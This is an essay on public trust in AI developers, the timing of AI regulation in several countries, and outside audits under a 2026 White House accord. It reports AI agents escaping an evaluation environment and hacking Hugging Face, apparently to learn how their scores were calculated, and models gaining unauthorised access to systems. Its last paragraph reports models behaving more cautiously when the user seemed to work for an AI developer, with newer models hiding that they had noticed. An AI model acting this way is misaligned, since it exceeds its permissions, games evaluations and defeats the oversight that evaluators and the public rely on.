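The same survey provides some evidence against the importance of trust. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted AI companies more wanted less regulation. However, the link between trust and support for stronger rules weakened after controlling for how risky people thought AI was.

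Neither finding rules out an effect of distrust. Distrust of a developer may increase support for regulation by making its models seem more dangerous, and an analysis that holds perceived risk constant would hide this effect. Both surveys also measured existing trust rather than varying it at random.

Focus groups provide some suggestive evidence on how people respond to news of an actual AI failure. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious showed messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Before the second round, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment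 meant to contain it and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story, and many participants who had thought catastrophic risks far-fetched now found them plausible.

Engagious did not assign the scripts at random and also changed other parts of the script, so the two rounds are not an experiment. The incident seems to have changed people's beliefs more than their preferences. Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed rules, such as compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Distrust of government remained an obstacle in the second round. Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

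An experiment could separate distrust from fear by varying them independently. One group might read that a developer had hidden the results of an evaluation, although the model turned out to be harmless. Another might read that a model had caused serious damage, although its developer had tested it carefully and reported the results honestly. If distrust matters independently of fear, the first story should raise support for external regulation even among people who do not come to see AI as more dangerous.

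## Public trust in AI developers and the timing of AI rules

Most Americans distrust AI developers and want stricter rules for them. But California and New York passed the country's main laws on developers in 2025, when trust was steady or rising in national polls. The European Union proposed its AI law in 2021, and the available polls cannot show whether trust had fallen by then. China was one of the first countries to regulate chatbots, and its people are among the most trusting of AI in the world.

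### The polls on trust

The longest series comes from Edelman, a public relations firm. It asks people how much they trust AI companies "to do what is right" and counts the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* reports that this share fell from 50% to 35% in the United States and from 61% to 53% worldwide in the five years to 2024. Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) gives a global figure of 56% for 2025, up one point from the year before. That implies 55% for 2024 rather than 53%, perhaps because the two figures cover different countries.

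In 2025 Edelman put this question to only a fifth of its sample. If it did the same in earlier years, only about 200 Americans answered each time, and chance could produce a difference of up to about ten points between two surveys. A 15-point fall is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. Few people had heard much about AI in 2019, so it is also unclear what they had in mind when they answered. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) shows that even in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, only 26% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% in February 2026.

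The other series began after ChatGPT's release. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, so respondents may have been thinking of a bank or an employer rather than an AI developer.

Pew's question is closer to the subject because it measures confidence that US companies will "develop and use" AI responsibly. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% answered "not too much" or "none", and the share choosing each level of confidence changed by no more than one point between the two surveys.

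The polling company Morning Consult asks every day whether people trust particular brands "to do the right thing". According to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), average net trust in ten AI brands (the share of people who trust them minus the share who do not) rose from 6.2 points in early 2025 to about 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. But on average 58% of people had no opinion of a brand, and about three-quarters had no opinion of developers such as Anthropic and xAI.

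| Poll | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, from Edelman | Americans who trust AI companies to do what is right | 50% (2019) | 35% (2024) |
| Gallup | Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |
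| Laughlin | Trust minus distrust, average of ten AI brands | 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |

These polls suggest that American trust in AI developers fell before 2024, partly recovered in 2025 and slipped again in 2026. Some of the early fall was part of a broader decline, since Edelman also found that American trust in technology companies of all kinds fell significantly between 2015 and 2025.

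Individual polls show that trust is low. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three years earlier, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The lower 2026 figure does not show that trust improved, because the questions differ and the earlier poll came from a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI.

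### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Trust in AI can differ from trust in the companies that make it. Edelman, which asks about each separately, found that 49% of people worldwide trusted AI in 2025, while 56% trusted AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted the makers less than the technology, so the order seems to depend on the survey.

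In the United States, worry about AI has recently grown more than distrust of companies. Gallup found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026, an increase twice as large as the fall in trust. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports nearly the same share, 64%, in a September survey by a different pollster.

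People who are pessimistic about AI are more likely to want it regulated. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, and still 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

Distrust of companies also goes with support for rules, but many people who trust developers want rules too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 24% had at least some trust in the companies' leaders. The two groups must overlap by at least ten points, so at least two-fifths of those who trust the leaders want the standards. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, calls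 distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. In that survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, but the question was about building data centres.

Public opinion of AI can improve while demand for rules grows. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, compared with 46% and 45% a month later. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, over the same month, the share who named AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 16% to 21%. That share had been 7% in December 2025. The share who wanted more regulation had risen much less since December, from 60% to 66%.

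In Culpepper and Lee's terms, Americans already wanted rules, and in 2026 they came to care more about them. Even so, 61% named inflation and the cost of living, nearly three times as many as named AI.

### When the rules came

The table sets the main decisions beside what polls can show about trust in developers at the time.

| Date | Decision | Trust in developers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | Unknown; Edelman's published figures skip from 2019 to 2024 |
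| April–August 2023 | China drafts rules on generative AI and brings them into force | No regular poll on developers in China |
| July 2023 | News breaks that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI | Low in one advocacy poll |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety test results | Lower than in 2019 |
| May 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act | Lower worldwide than in 2019 |
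| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 | Low |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Low |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 against blocking state AI laws | Low but rising |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs a milder bill, SB 53 | Near its peak for the year |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws in court | Probably just past its peak |
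| October 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI | Slightly lower than in 2025 |

**The European Union.** Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in 2019, before becoming president of the European Commission, and the Commission proposed one in April 2021. The published Edelman figures cover only the start and end of a five-year fall in trust, so they cannot show whether most of it came before the proposal or after ChatGPT's release. The early Harris polls on medicine have a similar gap.

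The Commission's reasons for regulating AI suggest that it was not responding to distrust of developers. It wanted a single set of rules so that member states would not each write their own. It also hoped that rules would make people trust AI enough to use it, and its 2020 discussion paper was subtitled "A European approach to excellence and trust".

The original proposal barely covered general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the duties for their developers after ChatGPT appeared, and the final law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. ChatGPT drew attention to a bill that was already under way, much as the Snowden leaks did for European privacy law, although it did so through its success rather than a scandal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on risky uses of AI. It did so despite low trust in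 Germany, where only 39% of people had said a month earlier that they trusted AI, according to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

China's government published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and brought a softer version into force that August. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic images and video, which suggests that the new rules were part of a wider programme to control information online. Edelman's figures imply that 78% of Chinese people trusted AI that November. People in China may give guarded answers to such surveys, but nothing suggests that a fall in trust led to the rules.

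American trust in AI companies had already fallen 15 points by November 2023, when Edelman conducted its 2024 survey. Three months later, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. This order fits the claim that falling trust comes first, although Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, before the survey.

Distrust explains much less about when a law passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year later. In between, Pew found no change in confidence in AI companies, and Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI was rising. These polls were national, and opinion in California may have moved differently, but something other than growing distrust probably explains why Newsom signed the second bill.

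The bills' contents and expert advice are more plausible explanations than declining public trust for why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue them for the harm if they failed, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. After the veto, Newsom also appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended much of what went into SB 53.

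New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act also requires safety plans and incident reports.

US federal policy changed direction without a matching change in trust. Trust was low both when Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests and when Trump revoked the order. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes months of internal deliberation in 2026 and a further executive order that the government scrapped. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month the White House also announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

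The Federal Trade Commission has been more active, using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Its investigation of OpenAI became public in July 2023. In September 2025, after reports of harm to teenagers, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. That investigation began in the summer, as demand for regulation was growing, but the subpoenas' subject matter suggests that safety incidents prompted it more than polls did. An inquiry can end in binding orders, but it is not a new rule.

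Trust in the United States fell far enough in Edelman's figures to meet the ten-point test suggested earlier, which predicts that Congress will pass a law by about 2028. If state laws count, the prediction came true three years early with California's law, but that law might have passed even without the fall in trust.

### Do less trusting places regulate first?

If distrust leads to early rules, the least trusting countries should have regulated first. The table compares Edelman's figures for trust in AI in October 2025 with Laughlin's figures for net trust in ChatGPT in 2026.

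| Country | Trust AI (%) | Net trust in ChatGPT (points) | National rules on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | not covered | Binding rules on generative AI since 2023 |
| India | not covered | 73 | Voluntary guidelines in 2025 |
| Vietnam | not covered | 60 | AI law passed in 2025 |
| Brazil | 67 | 56 | Senate passed a bill in 2024 |
| South Korea | not covered | 47 | AI law passed in 2024 |
| Germany | 39 | 22 | EU act, adopted in 2024 |
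| Japan | not covered | 21 | Law of 2025 that promotes AI and sets no penalties |
| France | not covered | 20 | EU act, adopted in 2024 |
| United States | 32 | 18 | No general federal law |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 11 | No general AI law |
| Australia | not covered | 7 | Government dropped plans for compulsory rules in 2025 |
| Canada | not covered | 3 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

Public trust and binding AI rules show no consistent relationship across these countries. The four English-speaking countries at the bottom of the table have no general national AI law, while China, South Korea and Vietnam have both high trust and binding rules. But India has high trust and voluntary guidelines, and the less trusting EU countries have the most detailed law.

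The trust figures are more recent than most of the laws, so the rules might have raised trust in some countries. The changes since November 2023 give little sign of this. Trust in AI rose by six points in Germany, where the EU's act came into force in August 2024, and by ten in Britain, which passed no such law. It rose by nine points in China and by 14 in Brazil. Edelman's results for China also vary widely between polls. *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) puts trust there at 72%, 15 points lower than in Edelman's poll of October 2025.

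Comparing trust levels across countries is risky because people in some countries are more likely to answer any question positively. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, links high trust in China to the government's tight control of information. Looking at changes within a country avoids part of this problem. ChatGPT's net trust rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin reports a change between April 2025 and April 2026. It fell in the other three, the United States, Canada and Australia, none of which has a general national AI law. If distrust does lead to regulation, these three should be among the next countries to pass one.

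Britain is the clearest case so far of public distrust of AI companies without an AI law. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular. TechRound describes a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. The British case counts against the claim that low trust is enough to bring regulation, but it does not test whether declining trust precedes regulation, because no British series shows trust in developers falling, and trust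 in AI itself has risen.

### Other explanations for the timing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Stigler's theory predicts that leading firms would want licensing because it keeps out weaker competitors. Congress did not create the agency. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so they fall on large firms and not new ones. Developers seem to have had more influence on how strict the rules were than on whether there would be any.

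In 2023, many AI researchers signed public letters. One called for a pause in training the largest models, and another compared the risk of human extinction from AI to the risk from pandemics and nuclear war. The American and European decisions of that year followed within months, and in California an expert report came directly before the law. Researchers may also be more persuasive than executives. In Edelman's October 2025 poll, 53% of Americans trusted scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI, and 27% trusted chief executives.

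This resembles the theory that elites lose faith first, but the legislators who wanted rules were listening to AI experts who were worried, and experts as a group are more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares two surveys from 2024 in which 69% of American experts and 21% of the public expected AI to benefit the economy.

**Incidents.** No disaster on the scale of the 1937 drug deaths came before any of the main laws. ChatGPT's popularity sped up the rules of 2023. Incidents matter more for the decisions of 2025 and 2026, including the inquiry into companion chatbots. The share of Americans who call AI a priority was rising when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, but it had been rising since December, and Navigator did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

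**Competition between governments.** American opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Fear of falling behind explains the lack of a federal law better than public opinion does, because Millman reports that 76% of Americans and 68% of Republicans thought in October 2026 that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among American states the effect seems to be the opposite, because New York could copy a law that California had already tested politically, and companies prefer two similar laws to two different ones.

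In the survey that Stanford HAI cites, 31% of US respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country and below the global average of 54%. This low trust might explain why Congress has passed no general AI law, although Singapore, which had the highest share at 81%, relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

Low confidence in the government does not seem to make Americans want less regulation. *Americans and AI 2026*, the written report on Pew's survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), shows that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in federal regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, after Trump returned to office. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. In the October survey that Millman describes, 86% of Democrats still said the government was doing too little. Many people may lack confidence in the government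 because it has done so little, not because they think its rules would do harm.

Distrust may have more effect on who people want to do the regulating. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

### How AI developers differ from doctors

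When British doctors lost self-regulation, Parliament changed who controlled an existing council with a register and disciplinary powers. AI developers have no such council. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can bar an engineer or a company for bad practice. Governments therefore have to create a regulator or give the job to an existing agency, and self-regulation does not end at a single moment.

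The shift from self-regulation to external regulation can be gradual, as it is in California. Under the state's law, each large developer writes its own safety plan and chooses its own evaluations, but the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the company breaks the plan. By the definitions used here, this combines self-regulated standards with external enforcement. The EU and China have gone further, since their officials can order a company to withdraw a model or suspend a service.

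Doctors also had more trust to lose than AI developers. Their ratings in Britain have been high since pollsters first asked about them, and most patients judge the profession partly by a doctor they have met. AI developers never had a long period of high trust or a bargain with the state that depended on their good conduct. They are more like banks or estate agents, whose ratings have sometimes stayed low for years without leading to new rules.

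Use and trust are also less closely linked for AI than for medicine. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, while confidence in the companies stayed the same. People who distrust a developer can keep using its product because it is useful, so developers may lose little business when trust falls. That gives them less reason than drug companies had in the 1930s to accept regulation to protect their reputations.

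The small number of leading developers makes any effect of trust harder to detect. Britain has so many doctors that one murderer among them hardly changed opinion of the rest. A scandal at one large AI company could lower trust in the whole industry, or only in that company. Opinions of AI companies can diverge. In brand polls, net trust in Google's Gemini rose six points in the year to April 2026, while net trust in xAI fell by more than five. A government can also negotiate directly with a handful of firms, which it could never do with every doctor, and may accept promises where it would otherwise have needed a law.

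## Who checks AI developers' evaluations, and why outsiders were brought in

AI developers mostly test their own models and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough for release. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would also hire outside auditors. A series of incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems probably did more to prompt the promise than public distrust did. The companies will choose the auditors themselves, and the agreement gives no outsider the power to stop a release.

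### How developers regulate themselves

The developer decides which dangers to test a model for, such as an ability to hack or a tendency to deceive users, and what result would be too risky. Its staff run the tests and usually publish a summary when the model comes out. Executives decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards first.

The same company therefore sets the standard, checks whether it has met it, and decides what to do if it hasn't, whereas doctors had to answer to a council of their peers even when they regulated themselves.

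A developer can also influence the result without being dishonest. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of 40 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 18 (45%) with one attempt at each task, and 26 (65%) with ten attempts at each and better tools. Both results are accurate, but only the second would trigger the safeguards, and the company chooses which test to run.

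Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to The New York Times, OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models broke into another company's systems. The newspaper saw emails in which executives called for faster testing.

### Outside tests before the accord

For several years, some developers have let outsiders test their models. METR, a non-profit research group, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and not on developers' fees, but each developer decides whether to give it access, how early and to what.

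Government institutes work on similar terms. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements. In the United States, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement by the three companies to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the models' capabilities and security before public release. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs developers' money, but neither can block a release.

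In August 2026 the White House and leading developers agreed on a broader voluntary framework for the most capable models. The government did not publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged President Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. Keeping the exact test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer that knows them could train a model to pass. But if the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot tell what officials do after a bad result.

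The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests. Developers can meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code agrees to have independent evaluators test such a model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer picks the evaluator, but the European Commission can also appoint its own experts, demand access to a model and fine a company that breaks the act.

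California's 2025 law requires developers to explain in their safety plans how they use outside evaluators and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far those evaluators were involved. It does not require an outside audit, which the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required every year.

### What the six companies promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord's name uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that term.

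Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of checks. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team will check whether those controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company deals with any problems.

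The accord set no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part in those talks. Reuters reported the White House statement in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) covers the statement in more detail.

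| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members review whether the company is keeping its promises |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are "internal standards", and the board review is only an aim.

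None of these promises is legally binding in itself. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing them and that Trump called them "morally binding". Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, report that House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as leaving room for tougher federal rules.

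Existing laws might still make some of the promises enforceable. If a company promised an audit in the safety plan that California requires and then did not have one, the state could seek a fine. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. The accord itself provides for neither, and both would depend on officials choosing to bring a case.

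### Who controls each check

Whether an outside check counts as external regulation depends on who controls it, so the table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's voluntary tests | Developer and METR agree | METR's donors | Whatever the developer grants | Developer |
| US and British government institutes | Developer agrees to government tests | Taxpayers | Early versions of some models | Developer |
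| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Enough to carry out the tests | Developer; the Commission can enforce the AI Act |
| California's law | Developer, if it uses one | Usually the developer | No minimum | Developer; the state can act if the company breaks its plan |
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Not defined | Developer and its board |

The accord is self-regulation with outside help. An auditor may find a serious problem, but only the company can fix it or delay the model. Trump described the policy similarly, telling Gold and Talcott that "there should be tremendous self-regulation". The arrangement resembles American accounting before the Enron scandal, when the board overseeing auditors had no legal powers.

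The EU's system is external regulation, even though developers do most of the testing, because officials can demand evidence and punish companies that break the law. Audits under the American accord would also become part of external regulation if a regulator approved each auditor, received the reports directly and could act on them. The tests would not have to change, and developers could still pay for the audits.

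### Why the companies agreed to auditors

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an outside organisation, investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and planned an independent review by METR.

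The main possible causes of the accord are these incidents, public distrust, pressure from experts and the companies' own interests. Process tracing requires knowing the exact order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI; OpenAI publishes a plan for federal rules |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic reports three incidents |
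| Early August | Developers and the White House agree on a confidential voluntary framework |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies |
| 18 September | Anthropic announces that the consulting firm Accenture will do this work |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 3 December | The companies and the White House agree on deadlines |

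There is strong evidence that the recent safety failures shaped the accord's content and brought it forward. The attack came about two months before the accord, and the companies promised controls to keep models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways". A general effort to reassure the public would not have needed that detail. Duball and Basu both link the accord to the failures.

They do not explain why the accord is voluntary. The administration probably applied an existing preference for self-regulation to a new problem, since the June executive order had already led to a voluntary framework and Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. That preference also fits the theory that a government's wider plans, rather than distrust of one industry, determine the form of regulation.

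OpenAI was asking for federal rules before the July incident. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company argued that important choices about AI should go through "democratic processes". Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published the plan the same week its head, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI may sincerely want democratic rules and also want to help write them.

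By September the companies had more reasons to accept audits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors about unpredictable legal claims over its products. OpenAI already faced a private lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Outside audits might reassure investors and customers, and a voluntary accord is less burdensome than a strict law. Anthropic had announced its arrangement with Accenture 11 days earlier, so promising to use an outside evaluator added little to its existing commitments.

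This differs from Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. The accord cannot keep competitors out, because it places no duties on companies that did not sign it. The signatories more likely agreed to it because it might reassure people without a law. But drafts of the accord would be better evidence than its terms, since they could show whether the companies proposed the auditors or the White House insisted on them.

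Expert pressure alone cannot explain the timing, because researchers had been asking for independent tests long before 2026. In June 2025, the experts Newsom had appointed recommended outside assessments of AI risks. The incidents strengthened the case for such proposals. Amodei's 12 September essay is the closest match in timing and content, but he runs one of the companies that signed, so the essay is as much evidence for company interests as for expert pressure.

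Americans already distrusted AI companies, so public distrust barely passes the hoop test as an explanation for the agreement. They distrusted the companies almost as much in 2024 and 2025, when the companies made no such agreement. Gallup's measure of trust fell only slightly between 2025 and 2026, which can hardly explain a sudden meeting at the White House.

Company leaders mentioned trust when they signed. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." These public statements are weak evidence of motive, because executives would probably say the same even if they were mainly worried about lawsuits or new laws. A private memo about falling trust would be stronger evidence.

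The White House may also have been thinking about the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. More Americans were naming AI as a priority, and promising audits let the administration respond without a law restricting companies. If so, public opinion helped bring about the accord, but through growing attention to AI rather than a large new loss of trust. The incidents could have caused both the attention and the accord.

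California's lawsuit came too late to have prompted the accord. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unlike the accord's auditors, a court can impose consequences on OpenAI. The state brought the case without a new AI regulator, so existing laws can provide some external control while politicians argue over new ones.

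### Whether the public cares who runs the tests

People prefer outside control when pollsters describe it to them. Quinnipiac found this when it asked about independent safety standards, and Navigator when it asked about independent experts. But neither poll shows whether people know who tests models now. Someone could support independent standards while assuming that the government already checks every model. Almost half the British public made that kind of mistake about checks on doctors in 2005. People probably misunderstand AI checks in a similar way, since the arrangements are newer and more technical, but no national poll seems to have tested this.

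A useful poll would first ask people who they think runs safety tests. It could then tell a random half of respondents that developers choose and run most of the tests themselves, and ask everyone whether they trust the results. If the two halves gave similar answers, public concern about who runs evaluations probably would not explain demands for regulation.

### Proposals for independent audits

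Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside companies to verify whether a promised slowdown in AI development was real. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the plan gives evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish their findings and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

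The plan soon raised the question of who should pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's evaluators will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, which will fund the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so an unfavourable report could put a much larger business relationship at risk. Arthur Andersen's consulting fees similarly gave it a reason not to upset Enron.

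Anthropic agrees that direct payment is not ideal. It would prefer money from a common fund or the government, but neither source exists yet. Under a common fund, developers could pay a fixed contribution and an independent body could assign the auditors, so no company could reward a lenient auditor with more work. A less drastic remedy would be to follow the American accounting system. Companies there still pay their auditors, but a public board inspects the audit firms, and the law restricts the consulting work those firms can sell to the companies they audit.

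The accord has no comparable rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess its own work. It could also agree to ignore a major risk and issue a favourable report on everything else. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and reports that state what the assessor did not examine. The gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain from these rules.

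An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also warns that, without minimum standards, lenient auditors may win business from careful ones. In an invented example, one in five models is unsafe. A strict auditor passes 90% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones, so about 3% of the models it passes are unsafe. A lenient auditor passes 99% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones, so about 13% of the models it passes are unsafe. A developer is more likely to pass with the lenient auditor, and customers see the same favourable result from both. Hiring an auditor therefore proves little until others can check the auditor's methods.

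Cost is another objection, especially for small developers. Desai accepts that expensive assessments could exclude them, and proposes matching the requirements to the risk. That would probably mean full audits for companies that build the most capable models and simpler checks for others. It would also keep safety rules from becoming the kind of barrier to competition that Stigler described.

The harder objections concern what auditors can learn. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks access to documents is not enough, because an auditor with a million files may find nothing useful without staff to explain them. But he also expects evaluators who share an office and social life with employees to become reluctant to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural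 capture". Rotating evaluators between companies might help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the company's power to redact reports. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published security flaw could help attackers. But if a regulator received the full report and the public saw a shorter version, the company would not be the only judge of what to hide. The accord does not provide for this.

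Qualified people are scarce too. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, since nobody can properly audit work they do not understand. Developers also want to hire those experts. Government institutes and non-profits can train more people, but probably not before the December deadline.

Even a skilled and independent auditor may not see how a model normally behaves. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer mentioned it.

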